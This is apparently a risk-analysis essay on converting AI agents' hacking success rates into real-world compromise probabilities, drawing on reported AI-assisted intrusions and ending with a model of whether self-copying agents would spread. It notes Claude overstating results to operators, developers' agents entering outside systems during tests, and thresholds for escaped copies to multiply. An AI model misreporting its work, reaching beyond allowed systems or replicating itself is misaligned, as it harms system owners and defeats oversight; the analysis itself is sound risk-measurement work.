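Even the first two cases give at best a rate per organisation, and one organisation can own thousands of hosts. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting into an organisation with 1,000 equally exposed and independent hosts, the chance of compromising any given host would be about 0.01%.

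### A handful of thirty targets

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's "handful" means three. The observed rate is then 3 of 30, or 10%, with an exact 95% interval of about 2% to 27%. If it means five, the rate is 17%, with an interval of about 6% to 35%. A conversion that predicted success against half of such targets would be hard to reconcile with either count. Predictions of 7% and 20% would both be consistent with either, so the case is useful for little beyond detecting gross errors in a conversion.

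One group chose all thirty targets and attacked them with the same framework, so a fault in that framework could have made many of the attacks fail. Those intervals don't account for this either, because they treat the targets as independent draws from a wider population.

Some of the thirty targets may never have faced a full campaign. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, which would have cut off any attack still running through them. Counting an unfinished attack as a failure makes the success rate too low. If the bans had interrupted ten of the attacks and three of the other twenty had succeeded, the rate among completed campaigns would be 15%, with an interval from 3% to 38%. Statisticians call this problem censoring, and the standard methods for handling it require start and end dates for each attack.

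The count of successes is uncertain too. Anthropic can see only what happens through Claude, so it could have missed a target that the group entered later with other tools. But a count based on Claude's unchecked reports would have been too high, because Claude often overstated its results to its operators. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery.

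People also made decisions that a test would leave to the agent. They had to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Those few minutes can matter a great deal if the operator spends them dropping weak leads. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* treats the case as evidence that a model can make a skilled team more productive. The 10% is best read as a rate for such a team with a 2025 model.

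### Ten of nineteen organisations

Of the four cases, Cairn has the best count of targets. Ten of 19 organisations were compromised, or 53%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 76%. The count is "at least 19", so there may have been more targets, and any that were not compromised would lower the rate.

The definition of success is loose, however. Zorz (2026) explains in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that Unit 42 counted an organisation as breached if the attackers gained unauthorised access or pulled data. At a semiconductor company, the attackers created administrator accounts on a production system, which is clearly a compromise. At another organisation, an open registration page exposed about 500 user records, which may not have given the attackers control of any computer. The share of organisations that lost control of at least one host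 could therefore be well below 53%.

A per-attempt rate would be more useful for checking a conversion, but the totals don't show how many of the attackers' 25 operations succeeded, because Unit 42 could not match every operation to a target, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). Each operation was a separate run of the framework and lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

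They do give a range for the per-attempt rate if we assume, perhaps wrongly, that each operation targeted exactly one organisation and that the 25 operations account for all 19 organisations. At least ten operations must then have succeeded, one for each organisation breached, and at least nine must have failed, one for each of the other organisations. The remaining six could have succeeded or failed, so the rate would lie between 10/25 and 16/25, or 40% and 64%.

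Even a known rate in that range couldn't be used in the retry formula, because the attempts differed. Zorz reports that the attackers seem to have switched from DeepSeek V4 Flash to the stronger V4 Pro for repeat attempts on targets that had held out, so later attempts used a better agent on harder targets. The starting conditions also differed. Operators often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, but one task against a semiconductor supplier included network details and shared passwords that somebody had gathered beforehand, which a tester would count as a large hint.

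The case behind the 53% figure and the Claude case, with its illustrative 10%, differ in their models, targets, definitions of success and the evidence available to investigators. Unit 42 had logs from the attackers' framework, while Anthropic had records of Claude usage and could stop the campaign. The two figures therefore don't show that agents became five times as effective in a year, and no calculation from these totals can isolate the effect of better models.

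A single operator or small team also attacked all 19 organisations. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three groups of attackers have used the framework. A hundred victims could be half of the organisations these groups tried, or one in a thousand.

### Six hundred firewalls

Amazon's case has far more victims, but nobody outside the operation knows how many devices the attacker tried. The attacker scanned the internet for FortiGate login pages and got in where passwords were weak and there was no multi-factor authentication. The success rate would be 10% if the attacker tried 6,000 devices and 0.1% if the attacker tried 600,000. These totals are hypothetical, but AWS's account is consistent with either.

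The 600 FortiGate devices breached in one AI-assisted campaign and the 2,516 targets in the attacker's logs come from different stages of the attack, so dividing one by the other, which gives 24%, doesn't produce a success rate. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* reports that the logs show one system processing those 2,516 targets in 106 countries. Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* describes the same logs as covering "more than 2,500 potential targets". That system started from firewall settings the attacker had already stolen and tried to get further into the networks behind them. The logs could supply a denominator for this second stage, but AWS gives no count of successes, reporting only that the attacker took over the central account systems of "multiple organizations".

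AWS found clusters of compromised devices that seemed to belong to one large organisation or to one company managing firewalls for its customers, so the 600 devices are not 600 independent successes. If a single reused password opened fifty of them, those fifty provide about as much information about other organisations as one would.

The evidence is further limited because the attacker made very few attempts on each hardened host. According to AWS, the attacker "simply moved on to softer targets" when a system was hardened. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because services were patched, ports were closed or the intended flaw did not apply. The final assessment of one confirmed victim described key systems as "well-protected". The survival of hardened hosts is therefore weak evidence about what a persistent attacker could do to them, and the success rate on soft hosts doesn't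 apply to them.

This case also does not test a conversion from agents' success rates, whatever the denominator, because a person ran the attack. AI services wrote the tools and plans, but the attacker had low to medium skill and struggled whenever conditions departed from the plan. The AI-written plans included expected success rates. Anyone with the full files could compare those forecasts with the results the attacker logged, which would test how well a model predicts success on real networks.

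### Failures that nobody reports

Many other incidents become public one at a time, because a victim called for help or an investigator found something striking. Unit 42 describes an attack on an enterprise in which AI agents did damage in less than ten hours that would normally take human teams about two weeks. Investigators learned about the use of AI partly from the attacker, during negotiations. The case is good evidence of speed, but it is one success from an unknown number of attempts.

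Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* uses victim-side cloud logs to reconstruct an intrusion carried out with a framework called CyberStrikeAI. The intrusion involved eight user or program identities in four cloud accounts over 16 days. Such logs can be nearly complete for the accounts they cover, but they don't record any attempts on other targets. The eight identities should not be counted as eight hosts, nor the four accounts as four independent victims.

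The bias from selective reporting is easy to calculate if one knows how likely each outcome is to become public. Let $W$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds, $r_s$ the chance that a success reaches the public record and $r_f$ the chance that a failure does. The odds of success among published cases are

$$\frac{r_s}{r_f} \times \frac{W}{1-W}$$

If the true success rate is 2%, and half of the successes but only 2% of the failures become public, successes will make up 34% of the published cases. An analyst who checked a correct conversion against the published cases would conclude that it was 17 times too low.

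Successes can also be recorded less often than failures, because a failed attempt may set off alarms while a successful one can go unnoticed for months. In that case $r_s$ is smaller than $r_f$ and the published share is too low. The ratio $r_s/r_f$ surely differs between sources, and is probably close to one in the attackers' own logs and very large in reports from companies that victims hire after a breach. Since nobody has measured it, we can use the formula to see how large the distortion might be, but not to correct it.

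AI developers' own accidents raise the same difficulty. In 2026, OpenAI's agents entered an Australian Medicare portal and systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that Astra, then an upcoming model, had no part in the Hugging Face incident. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

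Two systems were entered, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of systems the agents tried to enter. That number should be available here, because a developer can log everything its agents do in a test and could therefore list each outside system they tried to enter and what happened. AISI's count of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs is a partial example. It measures how often runs went out of bounds rather than the share of outside systems that were compromised.

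### The rise since September 2026

Official statements show that AI-assisted attacks have increased, but they don't give a success rate. Britain's NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed the rise since September and that it affected organisations in several sectors. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using ARTEX.

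The number of incidents is roughly the number of campaigns multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. A tripling could come from three times as many campaigns, a success rate three times as high, or some of each. The NCSC's description fits the first explanation best. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness and no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack, and it emphasised speed, scale, persistence and low cost. If that is right, the rise comes mostly from a higher chance that somebody attacks a given host and a larger number of attempts $k$, and less from a higher $p_i$.

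Wiz's figures have the same ambiguity. Wiz had previously counted nine incidents, and McCarthy and Ramati report that companies disclosed twenty more in about three weeks and that requests to Wiz's incident-response team tripled. Those numbers depend on how many victims notice an attack and then disclose it or ask Wiz for help. News of AI attacks could make all three more common even if the success rate stayed the same.

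Recent attack levels are also hard to judge. In late September, Martin wrote that attacks had not risen comparably to the surge in software patches. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that experts had still not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September. The statements may be consistent, since the earlier ones were about attacks in general. But investigators often learn of an intrusion long after it began, so an analyst who checks a forecast against last month's incidents will usually have an incomplete count.

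### Records that would give a rate

A usable record would list every target an attacker tried, including those the attacker failed to compromise. For each target, it would give the number of attempts, how the attacker chose the target, what humans contributed, why the attacker stopped and whether anyone confirmed the outcome. It would count hosts separately from organisations.

Companies that serve models are in the best position to compile this for attacks run through their services. Anthropic evidently could count the targets in the 2025 campaign, and its report would have been much more useful here if it had given the exact number of confirmed intrusions, with dates. A provider can see the agent's work in its logs but may need the victim's help to confirm the result. The logs also omit attackers who run open models themselves or buy access through illegal resellers, two routes that the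 NCSC considers important in the recent rise.

Files that attackers expose by mistake fill part of that gap. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes an attacker whose agent accidentally put its own working files on the internet. Unit 42 could then read the agent's instructions and see that it had tried to exploit more than 400 targets. McCarthy and Ramati call poor security among the operators a trend, since ARTEX originally left its control page open to the internet by default. Such files include failures that no victim noticed, but they come from careless attackers, who may also be worse than average at breaking in.

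The agents in the ARTEX-Harvester campaign left another clue. They labelled their work with task numbers that kept rising from one victim to the next. Statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks, and the same method could estimate how much the attackers did out of sight. If investigators have seen $n$ task numbers and the largest is $x$, the estimated total is

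$$\hat{T} = x\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right) - 1$$

For example, if investigators saw twenty task numbers, the highest being 40,000, they would estimate that there were about 42,000 tasks. This assumes that the numbering starts at one and that the tasks seen are a random sample, and neither is certain. To estimate the number of targets, investigators would also have to divide by the average number of tasks per target, because one target can take hundreds.

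Honeypots avoid the problem of missing denominators because defenders set up these decoy machines themselves and know how many there are. A research group could place many of them at random internet addresses, record every attempt on each and count how many were compromised. If 5 of 1,000 were compromised within a month, the monthly rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.16% to 1.2%. The same records would show how many times attackers try a host before leaving, which no published case reveals.

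Honeypots with a planted weakness are no better than test machines for estimating $v$. To estimate the risk to ordinary hosts, the group would have to copy the software and settings of a random sample of real hosts, including those with no weakness. The group could also measure the effect of closing off access by blocking intruders after the first detected failure on a randomly chosen half of the honeypots.

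Attacks can currently be attributed to AI because many agents label their own work and act conspicuously, but the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. Skilled attackers may also recognise a decoy and leave, which would make the measured rate too low. A honeypot at a random address attracts only attackers who scan for hosts or stumble on them. For hosts that attackers choose by name, the evidence has to come from the providers' or attackers' logs.

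## A complete conversion with numbers

The example below converts an invented agent's per-attempt success rate into the probability that it compromises a real-world host. The inputs are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and none describes a real agent or population of hosts.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds on an exploitable host, $p$ | 50% |
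| Closing probability, $d$ | 30% |
| Most attempts the attacker will make on one host, $k$ | 3 |
| Exploitable share of all hosts, $v$ | 4% |
| Exploitable share of the hosts that a search flags | 65% |
| Exploitable share of hosts like the named one | 0.5% |
| Cost of one attempt | $20 |

The 65% comes from the earlier search of 10,000 hosts, in which 360 of the 552 flagged hosts were exploitable. Success means control of the host, and for now we assume every exploitable host has the same $p$.

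### From one attempt to a campaign

If failures had no consequences, all three attempts would fail 12.5% of the time ($0.5^3$), so the attacker would succeed against 87.5% of exploitable hosts.

Closing lowers that figure. The attacker gets a second attempt only if the first fails and access stays open, which happens 35% of the time ($0.5 \times 0.7$). The chance of reaching a third attempt is 35% of that, or about 12%. Adding up the chances of succeeding at each attempt gives

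$$W_3 = 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.35^2 \times 0.5 = 73.6\%$$

Another 20% of campaigns end early because the attacker loses access, and the remaining 6% fail at the third attempt. With unlimited attempts, the attacker would still succeed in only 76.9% of campaigns, so the three-attempt limit lowers the success rate much less than losing access does.

### From a campaign to a host

The next step multiplies the 73.6% by the chance that the host is exploitable at all.

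| Target | Chance that it is exploitable | Chance that it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Random host | 4% | 2.9% |
| Searched-for host | 65% | 48% |
| Named host, of a kind exploitable 0.5% of the time | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Named host, known to be exploitable | 100% | 73.6% |

The agent is the same in every row, but the last probability is 200 times the one above it. Applying the retry formula to the 50% success rate from a test gives 87.5%. Reporting that as the risk to a random host would overstate the risk by a factor of about thirty.

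The 0.4% applies when the owner doesn't know whether the host has a usable weakness. An owner who can find out should replace it with 73.6% if the host has one, or zero if it doesn't.

All four probabilities also assume that somebody attacks the host. If attackers ran campaigns against only one random host in ten, the average risk to a random host would be 0.3%.

### What each success costs

With one attempt per host, an attacker who picks hosts at random succeeds 2% of the time (4% × 50%), so each success costs about $1,000. On flagged hosts the attacker succeeds 33% of the time, and each success costs $61.

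That $61 excludes the cost of screening hosts. One attempt on each of the 552 flagged hosts would compromise 180 of them, so the attacker must screen about 56 hosts for every success. At ten cents a host, screening adds less than $6. Screening first remains cheaper than attacking hosts at random until it costs about $17 per host, nearly the price of a full attempt.

Making up to three attempts per host raises the cost per success to about $1,470 for hosts picked at random and $72 after searching, if failures close off access equally often on every host. Campaigns against hosts with no usable weakness last longer because they never end in success. They average 2.2 attempts, compared with 1.5 on exploitable hosts, so much of the extra money is spent on hosts that can't be compromised. An attacker with plenty of hosts to choose from would therefore stop after one attempt, and the probability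 of compromise per host would drop from 2.9% to 2% for random hosts and from 48% to 33% after searching.

### Which input moves the answer most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values. The ranges are illustrative too.

| Input changed | Range | Random host | Searched-for host |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% | 48% |
| Success per attempt, $p$ | 20% to 80% | 1.5% to 3.7% | 24% to 61% |
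| Closing probability, $d$ | 100% to 0% | 2.0% to 3.5% | 33% to 57% |
| Attempts allowed, $k$ | 1 to unlimited | 2.0% to 3.1% | 33% to 50% |
| Exploitable share, $v$ | 0.4% to 40% | 0.3% to 29% | 11% to 71% |
| Share of other hosts flagged by mistake | 20% to 0.2% | no effect | 12% to 70% |

For a random host, the exploitable share $v$ affects the probability of compromise far more than any other input. Even the extreme values of $d$ and $k$ change the probability by less than a factor of two. For a searched-for host, the rate of false flags matters about as much as $v$. For a named host that the owner knows to be exploitable, $v$ drops out and the success rate per attempt matters most. Varying that rate across its range raises the probability from 37% to 93%.

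The price of an attempt affects these probabilities only if it limits how many attempts the attacker can afford. The cost per success is proportional to that price, so at $2 an attempt, a random success would cost $100.

The ranking depends partly on the ranges. The exploitable share has a hundredfold range here because nobody has measured it well, whereas testers can measure $p$ at least on their own machines. But halving each input in turn gives the same order. Halving $v$ cuts the risk to a random host by 50%, halving $p$ cuts it by 39%, and halving $d$ raises it by 9%.

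Changing one input at a time is the simplest and most common kind of sensitivity analysis, according to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of how analysts value flexible investments. It is also a local method, and Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) explain in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that local methods describe the uncertainty only around one particular set of inputs.

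Changing one input at a time can hide how much two inputs matter together. If $p$ is 5% instead of 50%, a campaign of three attempts succeeds against 11% of exploitable hosts. Allowing thirty attempts raises that to 15%, and removing the closing probability instead raises it to 14%, but doing both raises it to 79%. An attacker gains little from extra attempts if it loses access before using them, or from continued access if it stops after three attempts.

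Global methods avoid this by varying the inputs at the same time, which *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) recommends. The one-at-a-time table is still a quick way to find out which number to measure next, but an analyst shouldn't use it to rule out an input.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The table uses 4% as the value of $v$ and the rest of the range as a check. An analyst who doesn't know where $v$ lies between 0.4% and 40% might instead consider it as likely to be below 4% as above. If the analyst spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median is 4% but the mean is 8.6%, because the values above 4% are much further from it than the values below.

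The probability that one random host is compromised should be calculated from the mean, which gives 8.6% × 73.6%, or 6.3%. This is more than twice the 2.9% calculated from the median. The share of all attacked hosts that are compromised has a 90% range of about 0.4% to 23%.

For an organisation with 100 such hosts, the point estimate of $v$ instead overstates the risk. If each host has a 2.9% chance of being compromised and outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one is compromised is 95%. Averaging over the whole range of $v$ lowers this to about 80%, because there is a fair chance that exploitable hosts are rare and none of the 100 is compromised. No single replacement value of $v$ would correct both this overestimate and the earlier underestimate.

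*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a much more extreme example, from estimates of how many civilisations the galaxy contains. In its toy calculation, nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a star, and each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives one chance in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, the probability of an empty galaxy is then about $10^{-44}$. Drawing each factor from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time. A conversion has fewer factors and narrower ranges, but it also multiplies uncertain numbers and then applies the result to many targets.

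When several inputs are uncertain, the usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which SaferAI's models of cyberattacks also use. The analyst repeatedly draws random values for the inputs, runs the conversion on each set, and reports the mean and range of the results. The draws should reflect correlations between inputs. For example, owners who patch promptly probably also notice intruders, so a low $v$ should tend to come with a high $d$.

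To build SaferAI's models, Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). They fitted a beta or closely related distribution to each set of answers. Each simulation run drew all its inputs from the same expert, so that a pessimistic expert's estimates were used together. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), extends the results to the yearly probability of at least one successful incident.

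Two of Murray and colleagues' findings are reasons not to rely on best guesses. Experts asked for a single number tend to give the most likely value, and multiplying most likely values doesn't produce the most likely result or the average one. In the one scenario that human experts assessed, a ransomware attack on small businesses, the estimated harm with AI help was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. They also found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty in total risk, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

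The success rate per attempt needs separate treatment because testers know the average only roughly and the rate varies from host to host. A hierarchical model, with one level for attempts on a host and another for hosts in a population, estimates the average and the spread together.

Ignoring the levels makes the average look too precise. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 attempts at each, and the overall success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while grouping them by task gave 7.3. If the illustrative agent's success rate came from a similar test, the grouped calculation would put that rate between about 34% and 63%, and the risk to a random host between 2.3% and 3.3%. The uncertainty in $v$ still produces a far wider range of risk.

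The spread between hosts also lowers the compromise probability, as it did for free retries. Suppose that attempts succeed 90% of the time against half of the exploitable hosts and 10% of the time against the other half. The average is still 50%, but a campaign of up to three attempts succeeds against 59% of exploitable hosts instead of 74%, and the risk to a random host drops from 2.9% to 2.3%. In this example, the spread changes the result more than removing the closing probability would.

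*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI software for fitting hierarchical models to AI tests, including tests with fewer than 20 results. The models partly pool the data, so results on some tasks inform the estimates for others. A machine that survived three attempts would therefore get a low estimated $p_i$ instead of exactly zero. However, the analyst has to state a starting assumption about how success rates vary, and with so little data that assumption can affect the result considerably. The analyst also has to get $v$ from another source, because pooling can't supply it.

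### Whether copies of an agent would multiply

One use of a converted rate is to ask whether an agent that copies itself from host to host would spread or die out. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a model of population growth from biology. Let $N$ be the number of active copies. In each interval of length $\tau$, every copy makes one attempt to create more, and the attempt succeeds with probability $q$. A success adds $\kappa$ new copies on average, and a fraction $\mu$ of the existing copies is lost, for example because defenders shut them down. If the copies work independently,

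$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

so the population is expected to grow only if

$$q > \frac{\mu}{\kappa}$$

The number of copies at the start doesn't affect this threshold, because doubling the population doubles both gains and losses.

Take $\mu$ = 5% and $\kappa$ = 1, again for illustration, which puts the threshold at 5%. Let 30% of compromised hosts end up running a working copy, the same ratio as the 9 working copies from 30 runs with root in the Palisade experiment. With one attempt per host,

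$$q_{\text{random}} = 0.04 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6\%$$

$$q_{\text{searched}} = 0.652 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 9.8\%$$

Better targeting alone is enough to make the agent's population grow instead of dying out. A copy lasts 20 intervals on average. An agent that attacks at random would create 0.12 further copies in that time, which puts it far below the threshold, and its population would halve about every 16 intervals. An agent with the search would create nearly two, which puts it above the threshold, and its population would double about every 15 intervals.

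Point estimates are especially risky when a decision depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a safety rule that applies above a score of 25%, and ask whether a model that scores 24.9% is really harmless while one that scores 25.1% is dangerous. It is better to estimate the probability that the true value is above the threshold. In our example, the point estimates alone put random targeting below the growth threshold and searching above it. With the earlier uncertainty about $v$ and every other input fixed, the probability of exceeding that threshold is about 4% for random targeting and about 78% for searching.

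The 30% is probably the most generous input, because most real hosts lack the hardware to run the model. If fewer than about 15% of compromised hosts ended up with a working copy, the searching agent would also fall below the threshold.

The loss rate, on the other hand, could be too high. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in the cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, had a median dwell time (the time before detection) of 14 days. If the daily chance of detection is constant, that is a loss of about 5% a day, so the illustrative $\mu$ fits an agent that makes one attempt a day. An agent that made ten attempts a day would lose only about 0.5% of its copies per attempt, and even random targeting, at 0.6%, would just clear the threshold. Random targeting would also just clear it at one attempt a day if copies stayed hidden as long as the spies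 in Mandiant's data, whose median was 122 days. However, Mandiant's intruders were mostly people, and owners may notice a large language model running on their hardware much sooner.

The model also keeps $\kappa$ and $q$ constant however large the population becomes, which assumes that hosts don't run out. In the invented population of 10,000 hosts, one attempt on each flagged host would use up the list after 552 attempts and produce about 54 copies in total. The threshold indicates whether spread can begin, but is little help in predicting where it ends. Crawley and Tanaka also hold the loss rate constant, although a larger population would probably attract more attention. They assume that the mix of models and tools doesn't change as the population grows, and they call their work a toy theory that isn't meant to make precise predictions.

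Even above the threshold, a small population can die out by chance. In a simple branching process, where each member divides, dies or does nothing in each step, the probability of extinction is the death rate divided by the division rate, raised to the power of the starting number. *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* (2023) applies this result to cells. For the searching agent, the probability of extinction is 5% ÷ 9.8%, or 51%, starting from one copy, and about 0.1% starting from ten. So if one escaped copy failed to spread, that would be weak evidence that the agent is below the threshold.

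Crawley and Tanaka later drop the assumption that copies are independent. If copies share discoveries, their chance of success rises with their number, so a population that would shrink when small can grow when large. In one of their examples, where the threshold for growth is a 20% success rate, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and so decline, while a group of more than about 463 would grow.

In their formula, the chance of success approaches 100% as the group grows, which can't be right for hosts picked at random. Even if a large group got into every exploitable host it tried, and each one ran a copy, it would succeed on only 4% of attempts, below the 5% threshold. To exceed the threshold, the group would have to find weaknesses that a single agent misses, which would raise $v$, or choose its targets better.
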